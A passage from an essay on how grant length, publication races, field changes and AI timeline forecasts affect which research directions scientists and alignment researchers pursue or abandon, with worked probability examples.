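| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 |
| Be more accurate or reliable | 17% | +1.2 |

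Only the effect on speed is statistically significant. For less related projects, the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +2.6 points, so even doubling the length would lead very few professors to say they would try a new direction.

Doubling the length of a grant raised the willingness to take risks by about 7 points more among professors with tenure (a permanent post) than among those without it. This makes sense if a professor without tenure has to impress a committee in three years to keep her job, since that deadline stays the same whether her grant lasts four years or eight.

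More money didn't encourage new directions either. Professors offered larger grants were more inclined to expand their existing work and somewhat less inclined to start something unrelated, although the second result could be due to chance given the number of effects tested. Myers and Tham suggest that starting a project may require scarce inputs, such as a postdoc with the right training. If so, a small grant is enough to try a new direction, and a larger grant is easier to spend on existing work.

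The professors didn't seem to value extra time much. In a second question, they said how large a longer grant would have to be to appeal to them as much as a shorter one. On average, they would give up only about $57,000 for an extra year, or 7% of a typical grant in the survey. HHMI, by contrast, recently extended its grants from five years to seven on the grounds that stable support lets researchers take more risk.

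The professors were answering about imaginary grants and may not know how they would behave with a real one. Only 3.3% of those invited completed the survey, though their institutions, grants and publications were similar to those of non-respondents. The forced choice also measures priorities, so a professor who would start one new project and enlarge three old ones might not have mentioned the new one.

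More important, scientists usually keep working after a grant ends. A professor with a three-year grant usually hopes for another, and may already have other funding. She can start a six-year project and assume that someone will pay for the second half. So although grant length has a weak effect on the projects scientists choose, a date after which no further work would count could still have a strong one. The weak effect of grant length does suggest that two more years of funding would not by themselves send many scientists in new directions.

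### Racing to publish

A scientist can also run out of time because a rival is about to publish the same result. Her deadline then depends on other people, and she doesn't know when it will come. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) modelled a scientist who decides whether to start a project and how long to work on it. Every extra month improves the paper but gives a rival another month to publish first.

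The table gives an invented example of how the risk of losing affects a scientist's choice of how long to spend on a paper. It lists the paper's expected value for each length of time.

| Months of work | Quality | 5% monthly risk, loser gets nothing | 20% monthly risk, loser gets nothing | 20% monthly risk, loser keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 70 | 63.2 | 44.8 | 65.0 |
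| 3 | 80 | 68.6 | 41.0 | 72.2 |
| 4 | 85 | 69.2 | 34.8 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 87 | 67.3 | 28.5 | 75.3 |

In the model, a scientist with few rivals does best to work for four months and publish a paper with a quality of 85, while one with many rivals does best to publish after two months, at a quality of 70. Important questions attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will hurry most when working on them.

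Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of molecules such as proteins and deposit them in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank. The field suits the question because the database contains objective measures of each structure's quality. As predicted, structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, took less time and were of lower quality.

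The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. This suggests that the difficulty of studying important proteins is not the whole explanation, because these scientists should have had the same trouble, at least when working on similar proteins. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971.

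Losing a race seems to do less harm than the model might suggest. In an earlier analysis of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that winners get more attention, but that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish theirs. In the last column of the example, a beaten paper keeps most of its value, so the scientist can take five months even though the risk is still 20% a month. Scientists who overestimate how much they would lose by coming second will therefore rush unnecessarily.

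Speed can still be worth some loss of quality. A rough structure now may be more useful to someone designing a drug than a perfect one next year, and others can improve on it. Racing is wasteful when several teams hurry through the same work and someone then has to redo it.

Myers and Tham found that professors who were offered longer or larger grants put less emphasis on speed, which they take as a sign that scientists race partly to get resources. If so, secure funding could improve the quality of scientists' work even without changing what they work on.

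### The cost of changing direction

In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to examine whether scientists who change direction produce good work, which the research on grants and races above does not show. They measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals her new paper cites with the journals she used to cite.

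For example, suppose her earlier papers cite virology journals 80 times and immunology journals 60 times, while her new one cites virology journals 30 times and economics journals 40 times. The length of each list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is 100 for the old list and 50 for the new. The overlap is the product of the two virology counts divided by the product of the two lengths, or 2,400/5,000 = 0.48. The distance is 1 minus the overlap, or 0.52, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no journals in common).

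Hill and colleagues found that the further scientists move from their earlier work, the steeper the drop in their new work's impact. This penalty appears in almost every field and has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19, which is informative because the pandemic gave them a reason to move that was unrelated to how their old projects were going. In ordinary times, scientists may leave a field because they are running out of ideas, and would then have written weaker papers wherever they went.

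The penalty may have several causes. A scientist who pivots knows less about her new field, such as which results nobody trusts, and this may make her work worse. She may also be less well known there, so that fewer people read and cite her paper even if it is just as good.

Gatekeepers may add to the problem. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty for people who apply for a doctorate in a different discipline from the one they studied. These applicants also had slightly lower academic achievement on the available measures, so part of the penalty may reflect differences between applicants rather than the change of discipline. The data come from one large research university, and the study notes that less selective universities may be more lenient. Where such a penalty exists, it keeps out some people who would bring new ideas to a field.

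Despite the penalty, scientists have recently been making larger pivots. According to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), the average pivot size among advanced authors rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while it stayed fairly stable among junior authors. It rose most clearly among authors from low- and middle-income countries where English is not the main language, from 0.270 to 0.315. This increase probably comes mostly from China. Average pivot size hardly changed among authors from rich English-speaking countries.

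Language models may have made it easier to learn the basics of a new field or to write for its journals. But the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the change, and larger pivots aren't necessarily better. The difference between senior and junior authors resembles the survey result on tenure, since in both, people with more security seem more willing to take risks.

The pandemic also provides the best argument against treating the penalty as a reason to stay in one's field. A paper's citations measure how much other researchers used it, which may have little to do with how much good it did. Suppose an epidemiologist's work on COVID-19 would be half as good as her usual work on malaria. If a COVID-19 paper is worth three times as much as an equally good malaria paper, she does 50% more good by switching, even if fewer people cite her. Switching would be a mistake only if the COVID-19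 paper were worth less than twice as much.

This argument is weaker when many scientists make the same move. Each additional paper on COVID-19 probably became less valuable as thousands of scientists turned to the subject, and in Hill and Stein's model the competition would also have made each of them hurry. A newcomer to an urgent problem may therefore do more good by looking for a part of it where few others have her expertise. For instance, an expert on building ventilation could study how the virus spreads indoors without learning virology from the beginning.

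A scientist's first paper in a new field is likely to be her worst, so switching fields makes more sense when she has time to write better ones. However, Manso points out that on a team, it can be worth having at least one member give up more early success than she would if she worked alone, since everyone can use what she finds. A scientist close to retirement who tries a new method may never recover the time she put into it, but her younger colleagues will learn from her results whether to use it.

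## What short AI timelines change about which research is worth doing

An alignment researcher who expects transformative AI within a few years is in much the same position as a scientist close to retirement, except that her younger colleagues may run out of time when she does. If she gives up a slow research direction, she may have panicked or correctly judged that it couldn't pay off in time. One way to tell is to ask whether a calm person with the same forecast would also give it up.

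### A long direction or a short one

Suppose that every year there is a fixed chance that AI arrives and makes any unfinished human work useless. A researcher can choose a four-year project or a one-year project. If the yearly chance is 10%, she finishes the four-year project in time with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and the one-year project with probability 0.90. The four-year project is then better only if its result would be worth more than 0.90/0.66 = 1.4 times as much. If the yearly chance is 30%, the probabilities of finishing fall to 0.24 and 0.70, and the four-year project's result has to be worth more than 2.9 times as much.

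| Yearly chance that time runs out | Long direction finishes | Short direction finishes | Factor for a fresh start | Factor with two of four years done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.70 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 45% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

If the chance of arrival is 10% each year, the median arrival is between six and seven years away. If it is 30%, the median is just under two years away.

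The last column shows why starting and stopping are different decisions. The two years she has already spent matter only because they leave her with two years to go. At 30%, she has a 0.49 chance of finishing, and the long result needs to be worth only 1.4 times as much as the short one. A forecast that is a good reason not to start a long direction can therefore be a weak reason to abandon one halfway. After three years, the long direction takes no longer to finish than the short one, so the forecast gives her no reason to switch.

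These factors compare one long project with one short one, but she could spend the four years on a series of short ones. With no risk at all, she would finish four, so the long result would have to be worth four short ones to match them. At 10%, she can expect to finish 3.1 short projects, and the long result has to be worth 4.7 of them. At 30%, the figures are 1.8 and 7.4. So at 10%, most of the case against the long direction is that it takes four years, which would count against it even if AI never arrived.

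### Handing unfinished work to AI

The example treats unfinished work as worthless, which Nesov (2025) disputes in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He expects future AI systems to do alignment research, and thinks people could direct them to continue a half-finished research agenda. If nobody has started the agenda, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to work on. A researcher with two years left could therefore spend them making an agenda clear enough for AI to continue, even if humans alone would need decades to finish it.

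Nesov means agent foundations and decision theory, which study in the abstract what it means for a system to have goals and choose well. He contrasts them with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (getting safe work from a model that may be untrustworthy), which are more likely to be useful soon.

Suppose an unfinished long direction keeps a quarter of its value when AI arrives, while an unfinished short one keeps nothing. If the yearly chance of AI arriving is 30%, the researcher can expect 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.43 of the long result's value, and the factor for a fresh start falls from 2.9 to 1.6. At 45%, it falls from 6.0 to 1.7, and it never gets much higher than 1.7 at any yearly chance. If Nesov is right, a researcher should worry less about the date and more about how much her unfinished work would be worth to whoever continues it.

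The quarter is an invented figure, and several replies to Nesov imply that the true figure is lower. One commenter accepts that a half-finished paper on decision theory would help a future AI more than nothing would, but thinks short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from testing current models or working on AI policy. Nesov's argument doesn't show that theory is the better use of that time, because unfinished theory can keep some of its value and still be worth less than the alternatives.

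The same commenter worries that agent foundations may be looking in the wrong place, in which case passing it on could entrench bad ideas. If unfinished work did harm equal to a tenth of the finished result's value, the factor at 30% would rise to 4.3. A researcher can reduce this risk by recording her doubts and failed attempts along with her results.

The commenter also suspects motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on theory would like to hear that it still matters. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. People whose work produces results quickly are likewise tempted to believe that theory no longer matters.

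Even good unfinished work is useless if nobody sets an AI to continue it. One argument is that the leaders of AI companies will decide what their AI researchers work on, so an agenda they don't respect probably won't be pursued. A counterargument is that outsiders can already use models close to the best available, and will be able to direct them to any agenda they like. This depends on companies continuing to sell access. They might keep their best models to themselves if the models became too dangerous to release or more profitable to use in-house. If progress is also speeding up, a model three months behind the best could be far less capable.

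Nobody knows yet how well AI could do the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Success on tasks this short is weak evidence of how well AI could carry out a research agenda that takes years, though the rate is rising quickly.

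The AI that takes over the work may be untrustworthy, so people would have to check what it produced. One commenter concludes that the most useful things to leave behind are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can work at all. That could change the order of a researcher's work. She might begin with the hardest conceptual question and leave the heavy engineering until AI makes it easier. If a study needs years of observations, she should start it now, because even a clever AI can't go back and collect the missing data.

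### Whether early arrivals deserve extra weight

So far, a result that arrives just in time in 2027 has counted the same as one that arrives just in time in 2040. But a researcher may be able to do more good if AI arrives early. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists the main reasons. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on AI safety, so each of them matters more. It is also easier to predict who will build the AI and how. And someone who prepares for an early arrival can make new plans if AI comes late, but can't recover the lost time after preparing for a late arrival if it comes early.

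A career example in Multiplier, a newsletter from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, shows how much this can matter. A person can start a policy job in January 2027, or first take a two-year master's degree that makes her 40% more effective through 2036. The example draws on rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who places 15% of the importance of AI decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

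With these figures, she loses 15 points by taking the degree and gains 0.4 × 45 = 18, so she should take it. If work before 2029 does three times as much good, she loses 45 points and still gains only 18. Any weight above 1.2 reverses the answer. The threefold weight comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the article it may be totally wrong.

According to the article, Greenblatt sees roughly a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, but he expects many important decisions to come later. Research that can still inform those decisions has more time than those dates imply.

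In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue that the usual case for focusing on short timelines is incomplete. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They use "leverage" to mean the impact a person can expect to have if a given scenario comes true, regardless of how likely it is.

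One omission is growth in resources. Taylor and MacAskill put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, at 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. Researchers would also understand the problem better by then. But governments and other funders would probably have taken it up too, leaving fewer neglected opportunities.

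The other omission is the value of the future a researcher helps save. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future without one would go well. Taylor estimates this value by multiplying the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of reflection and cooperation. For 2027 she gets 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21, and for 2035 she gets 0.27. MacAskill's estimates for the same years are 0.044 and 0.068.

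Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world by her numbers, and 54% more by his. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately could reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 world. They think funders should aim closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year. People who want to improve the future in other ways should aim later still, since their work helps only if there is no takeover, and a takeover is probably less likely if AI comes late.

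Taylor and MacAskill admit that these estimates are fragile, and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured 2027. Even if the estimates are right, a correction of 1.3 to 1.5 would only reduce a threefold weight on early arrivals to about two. For an experienced alignment researcher, the objection therefore weakens the case for prioritising early arrivals but doesn't reverse it.

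*When you plan according to your AI timelines* (Ladish, 2023) gives a different reason to plan for a longer horizon. Ladish thinks that if people succeed in aligning AI, it will mostly be because they first bought more time. He therefore plans around a date about 30 years away, although he gives a 70% chance of AI within 20 years. Jackson Wagner replied that effort matters most in cases where people only just succeed or only just fail.

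Wagner's point seems right, but close calls can come early or late. Suppose nothing started now could help if AI arrives within two years. The one-year project is then useful only if AI takes longer than two years, so at a yearly arrival chance of 30%, its chance of being useful falls from 0.70 to 0.49. The factor for the long direction falls from 2.9 to 2.0. So someone who thinks new work can't help if AI arrives very early has some reason to prefer slower work, even if she thinks an early arrival is likely.

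### Dividing the work by arrival date

Even researchers who agree about all of this should work on different things. Suppose ten of them put a 60% chance on an early arrival and a 40% chance on a late one, and that the value of work on each case grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. If all ten prepare for an early arrival, the expected value is 0.6 × √10 = 1.90. If three of them prepare for a late arrival instead, even though they think it less likely, the expected value is 0.6 × √7 + 0.4 × √3 = 2.28, about a fifth higher.

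Delaney proposes dividing people between short and long timelines according to what their positions allow them to do. Employees of leading AI companies and people in key government posts should concentrate on scenarios where AI arrives very soon, and high-school students on scenarios where it arrives later, even if their forecasts are identical. A student can't do much about AI that arrives next year, but may be an established researcher if it takes fifteen years. For the field as a whole, he leans towards planning around the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived.

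Work that has to happen in sequence needs some people from the start. Training students or building a new field takes years, and adding people later can't make up for a late start. This limits the argument that it is easy to switch from short to long plans later.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that some slow work, such as foundational research and doctorates, is still worth doing. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A person's best option is often several times better than the next, so he guesses that if that option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

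Ord thinks that society does too little to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of who is working on what. A researcher deciding whether to leave a slow research direction can more easily find out how many others would stay. Her departure may end the direction if she is one of two people working on it, but will make little difference if she is one of forty.

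### Forecasts that keep moving

Forecast dates also move, sometimes in opposite directions at once. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" on the prediction site Metaculus moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. But according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in about three months. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

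The forecasts are for different milestones, so both could be reasonable. But a researcher following only Metaculus would have thought she had over a year more than before, and one following only Kokotajlo, over a year less.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger change. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. An even chance of such AI by then corresponds roughly to the 45% row in the worked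 example.

The main cause was a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI can do. It estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic had become about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of help from AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November had been less than 4%.

Others drew weaker conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that most people in the field still expected extreme risks to be years rather than months away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice than on benchmarks, and that the length of those tasks is growing more slowly than the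 forecasts imply. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and thought some people were overreacting.

### When a new forecast should change a plan

A new forecast should change a researcher's choice only if it moves the factor past the value she puts on the long result relative to the short one. Suppose she thinks the long result would be worth twice as much. At a yearly chance of 10%, the long direction is worth 2 × 0.66 = 1.31 and the short one 0.90, so she should choose the long one. The two are about equal at 20%. At 30%, the long direction is worth 0.48 and the short one 0.70. She should therefore switch to the short direction if her forecast rises from 15% to 30%, but not if it rises from 5% to 15%.

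The threshold depends on her situation. If she is already two years into the long direction, she should stay with it unless the yearly chance exceeds 50%. If she thinks the long result would be worth five times the short one, she should start the long direction at any yearly chance up to about 41%. If unfinished work keeps a quarter of its value, the long direction is worth 0.86 at a yearly chance of 30%, so revising her estimate to 30% would no longer change her choice.

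Switching also takes time. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* measures what a revised forecast is worth to funders by taking the new forecast as correct and comparing the new best plan with the old one. By the same method, a researcher who has not yet started gains 0.70 − 0.48 = 0.22 by choosing the short direction at 30%. If she needs six months to learn the new field first, her chance of finishing the short project falls to 0.59, and she gains only about half as much. Someone who switched after every large revision in 2026 could have spent much of the year learning new fields.

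She should also ask how much of the revision reflects new evidence. Several well-known forecasts shortened in November because of the same METR report, so she shouldn't count each one as a separate reason to hurry. Some of the news was also older than it seemed. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier. A researcher who had already taken that estimate into account had less reason to change her plans.

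A forecast can also assume something that a research plan should not. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though they call for such a slowdown. If there is a 50% chance that AI arrives next year without intervention, and a 30% chance of an intervention that delays it past next year, a researcher should plan with a 35% chance that it arrives next year (70% of 50%).

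Waiting for the forecasts to settle is risky. The AI Futures Project expects a year of new data to narrow its forecasts on average, but notes that they could widen if AI starts to look further away. Zvi considers a plan bad if it needs AI to arrive after 2027 or if it fails when AI takes longer, a test that can be applied without knowing the date. A researcher on a four-year direction can partly meet this test without changing direction. If she expects a usable partial result in the third year, she can try to get it in the first and write it up so that a colleague or an AI could continue the work.

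## Whether urgency makes alignment researchers abandon directions too early

A short forecast can justify leaving a slow research direction, so a departure isn't in itself a sign of panic. The claim that urgency makes alignment researchers abandon directions too early needs four premises:

1. Researchers who expect transformative AI within a few years feel short of time.
2. The effects that psychologists have measured over seconds, days or weeks also hold for choices about years of work.
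3. Pressure makes people leave research directions.
4. They leave more often than their forecasts justify.

If each of the four premises has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, then all four together have a 24% chance (0.7⁴). Researchers could still be abandoning directions too early for another reason, such as short grants. None of the studies described so far followed alignment researchers as they chose or dropped directions, so the evidence for every premise is indirect.

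### Whether short timelines feel like pressure

Many people in the field say they feel hurried. Anna Salamon reports in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) that various people told her they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. Others told her they had lost their serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of AI safety or effective altruism. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which a Google DeepMind team explains why it changed direction, describes a widespread feeling that "timelines have gotten too short to do the actual work".

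In a survey of 80 people who worked on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 54% reported anxiety or worry, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. People with such problems may have been more likely to respond, and the figures don't separate AI safety from the other causes.

They also don't show that forecasts caused the strain. Doctoral students and postdocs report similar problems, and many people in AI safety share their working conditions, with short fellowships, repeated applications and few permanent posts. A researcher whose fellowship ends in three months may feel just as hurried even if she expects AI in 2045.

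Individual accounts differ too. One person who has run his own projects in the field since about 2015 thinks he would work about as hard if his timeline became five years shorter or fifteen years longer. A forecaster, however, was relieved when his timeline lengthened.

A date years away may not feel like a deadline. Gersick's teams paced themselves by a date they knew, but a researcher who gives AI an even chance of arriving by 2031 has no fixed end date and so no midpoint. Her sense of urgency may come in bursts, for example when a company releases a new model or a well-known forecaster revises a prediction. Each burst would last a few days, and an annual survey could easily miss it.

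The first premise is therefore plausible for many researchers, but nobody knows how much of their pressure comes from AI timelines. It would be easy to find out more by asking the same people every month when they expect AI and how hurried they feel. If the two answers changed together after large forecast revisions like those of 2026, that would be much better evidence than the testimony.

### From milliseconds to years

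Whether a laboratory effect carries over to a research career depends on what causes the effect. The 400-millisecond limit in Wu and colleagues' experiment left people too little time to weigh what they didn't know. A researcher can spend a week choosing a direction, so this cause hardly applies to her.

The need for closure is a better candidate, because the desire to settle a question can last for months. The closest evidence comes from Amabile and colleagues' diary study, where pressure in a project's first week was associated with less creative thinking in its first half. But this was a correlation, and even the longest projects were far shorter than a research programme.

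A project that takes years also depends on many smaller decisions about whether to continue. Suppose a researcher has a good four-year direction and reviews it every month, or 48 times. If she has a 1% chance of wrongly dropping it at each review, she has a 62% chance of reaching the end (0.99⁴⁸). If pressure raises the monthly risk to 2%, her chance falls to 38%. Pressure could therefore end many good projects even if its effect in any one month is too small to notice.

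Mistaken decisions to stay don't build up in the same way. Suppose her direction is hopeless, and she has a 50% chance of recognising this at each review. On average, she will leave after two reviews. If pressure halves that chance, she will leave after four, two months later. At the next review she can reverse a decision to stay, but a decision to leave is harder to reverse once her collaborators have moved on and she has started to learn another field.

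Pressure could therefore make people stay too long in most cases and still do more damage in the few cases when they leave too early. The example assumes that each month's mistake is independent of the last, which is probably too pessimistic. A researcher who has decided to stay at ten reviews may have good reasons, and will remember them at the eleventh.

### Staying too long and leaving too soon

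Most of the experiments count against the third premise. Hurried people repeated their last choice, kept using a practised formula and settled on early information. A researcher who behaved like them would stay with her current direction. Similarly, Google DeepMind's team thinks many researchers in its own field persist too long with unproductive lines of work, and its members have supervised enough projects for their impression to be some evidence.

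If urgency makes researchers abandon directions too early, it must do so in some other way. It may, for example, make them prefer quick results. People under severe pressure tend to compare options on a single attribute, and a researcher worried about AI timelines may compare projects only on whether they will finish in time. She will then favour the shortest project, even if a longer one is worth several times as much and has a good chance of finishing. The mere urgency effect suggests she might do this even when she has time for the longer one.

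Researchers may also copy each other. Someone who has no time to assess a direction herself may abandon it because respected colleagues have. This kind of pivot is exploitation, and for the field as a whole it is closer to repeating the last choice than to trying a new one. So the experiments on repetition may be compatible with frequent switching, provided that each researcher repeats the group's choice rather than her own.

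New models give researchers another reason to switch directions. Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to watch for new capabilities because fewer people have studied them. The team thinks a newcomer can achieve much more by studying models that reason at length before answering than by working on a technique that has had years of attention. This advice is sensible on any timeline. But a researcher who reconsiders her direction after every major release may do so several times a year, each time comparing the known difficulties of her own work with a topic whose difficulties nobody has found yet.

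Emergencies can also be attractive. A reviewer of Salamon's essay admits to being drawn to situations where every move is forced. If a building is on fire, nobody faces an awkward choice about what to do. Open-ended research is full of such choices, so a researcher may leave it for an urgent, well-defined task partly because she no longer has to make them.

Each of these explanations predicts something different about when people leave and where they go.

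| Why she leaves | When she leaves | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers quick results | When a shorter project comes up | To whatever finishes soonest |
| She copies colleagues | After people she respects have left | To their new direction |
| A new model prompts a fresh decision | Within weeks of the release | To whatever the model makes it possible to study |
| She wants her choices to be simpler | When her work is at its most uncertain | To a task with clear instructions |
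| Her forecast justifies it | After the forecast shortens | To work that can be useful sooner, unless she has nearly finished |

Dated records of projects could help distinguish the reasons researchers abandon a direction, though not perfectly, because a major AI release can shorten forecasts, create new topics and lead respected colleagues to switch projects, all in the same month.

### How to behave in a long emergency

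The fourth premise needs a standard for how much switching is justified. For a single choice between two directions, a researcher can consider the value of each and her chances of finishing it before AI arrives. But urgency can also affect how many hours she works, what she studies and how often she stops to think, which affect whether she recognises a good direction.

The first of Salamon's two principles for deciding how far to depart from normal life in an emergency is to consider how long the emergency will last. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may do well to skip sleep, but someone with a year will probably get more done by sleeping as usual. The same is true, over different periods, of skipping exercise, running up debts or calling in favours from friends.

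The second principle is that what a person should give up under pressure depends on how well she knows what would help. Suppose she will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage. She knows that money would help, so it may be worth working long hours at a job that dulls her mind. Someone who doesn't know what would help should protect her general abilities, such as her health, curiosity and friendships, because one of them is more likely to turn out useful than whatever she would trade them for.

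Salamon thought that the period of greatest risk from AI could be a couple of years away or more than thirty. She relied more on the second principle, because she didn't think anyone had an accurate picture of how to make AI safe. Her advice can therefore still hold under a shorter forecast. Someone who expects AI in three years but doesn't know what would make it safe has reason to read widely and try several approaches.

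This gives some support to the fourth premise. Researchers who leave open-ended work for a specific plan because time is short are acting as if they know the plan will help. That makes sense when they do know, as when they find a fault in a safety test that a company will use next month. Otherwise, a shorter timeline is a reason to try approaches that give answers sooner, but a poor reason to stop looking for others.

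A sense of emergency can also make people explore more. Salamon has heard that people who come close to death sometimes drop habits and obligations that no longer matter to them. She suspects that worry about AI could affect some researchers the same way, and that they might then choose work that could yield fresh insights over work that feels predictable. She suggests judging a person's reaction by whether their long-term abilities are improving, as when they start to exercise, study and try new things, or declining, as when they live on stimulants and have no time for textbooks.

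Long hours make more sense for some kinds of work than for others. On an engineering project with a clear specification that will last a year or two, a person will probably produce more working 60 hours a week than 35. Over 48 working weeks a year, that is 2,880 hours instead of 1,680.

For open-ended research, it matters more whether a researcher notices that her project is mistaken. Suppose she would notice this after three months at 35 hours a week, but only after eight months at 60, because she would be too tired and absorbed to see it sooner. She would then have 1,260 useful hours left in the year on the shorter schedule and 960 on the longer one. The five-month delay is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. If long hours delayed her by only two months, she would have 1,680 useful hours left on the longer schedule, which would then be the better choice.

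People can also misjudge how long they need to keep going. In 2009, one researcher told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or ten years, because by then so many others would have joined that her contribution would hardly matter. More than a decade later, she still thought it mattered.

*A simple argument for trying less hard* (Schmied, 2026) argues that, other things being equal, people who try to improve the long-term future should try less hard, for reasons beyond avoiding burnout. Schmied argues that these people often can't tell whether their work does good or harm. For example, research meant to make AI safer might speed up AI development. They therefore need to judge their work carefully, but trying very hard makes them more inclined to justify what they are doing and leaves them less time to question it.

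Schmied calls the effect on judgement well known in psychology but cites no study of it and doesn't say how large it is. The argument also implies that people who try too hard will stay with their current work, because they will find reasons to believe in it. If Schmied is right, urgency would mainly lead researchers to neglect evidence against their current direction, which would count against the third premise.

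One reply to Schmied is that questioning one's work is a way of trying hard, so the real danger is hurrying in a direction chosen beforehand. That seems right, and it makes the advice easier to follow. A researcher could work the same hours and spend one afternoon a week looking for reasons her project might fail.

Another reply compares the field to a court, where the prosecution and the defence are both biased but the better argument can still win. If so, the field can reach good conclusions even when individual researchers can't. Schmied answers that researchers get no direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future. A firm that misjudges its customers goes bankrupt, but nothing similar forces researchers to drop a mistaken safety agenda.

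The comparison with a court is stronger when the question is which directions the field should keep open. Ten stubborn researchers with different agendas preserve more options than ten reasonable ones who all respond to the same forecast by moving to the same topic. Their stubbornness can be useful even if most of them are wrong, but only if they are stubborn about different things, which a shared sense of urgency makes less likely.

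Some people have proposed setting a date for the whole community to reconsider its forecasts. If the situation in 2028 looks much as it did in 2025, they say, people should ask whether fear has been shaping those forecasts. Critics reply that many people with fairly short timelines expected AI in the 2030s, so an uneventful 2028 would give them little reason to change their forecasts.

How much researchers should change their minds when AI hasn't arrived depends on what they forecast. Suppose that in mid-2025 someone was evenly split between a 30% and a 5% yearly chance of AI arriving. If it hasn't arrived two and a half years later, she should lower her probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 32%. Someone who never expected AI before 2032 should hardly change her mind. AI's absence wouldn't show in either case that the original forecast came from fear, because a calm person can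 also overestimate a risk.

### One team that changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a useful test case because it explained in detail why it changed direction. The team used to aim for something close to a complete account of how a model works. In December 2025 it announced that it had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means working on specific safety problems, testing regularly on current models, and preferring the simplest method that works.

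Much of the disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each part would correspond to an idea people could understand. The team spent much of 2024 on this. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) says he learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was mainly trying to make the technique reconstruct a model's activity more accurately.

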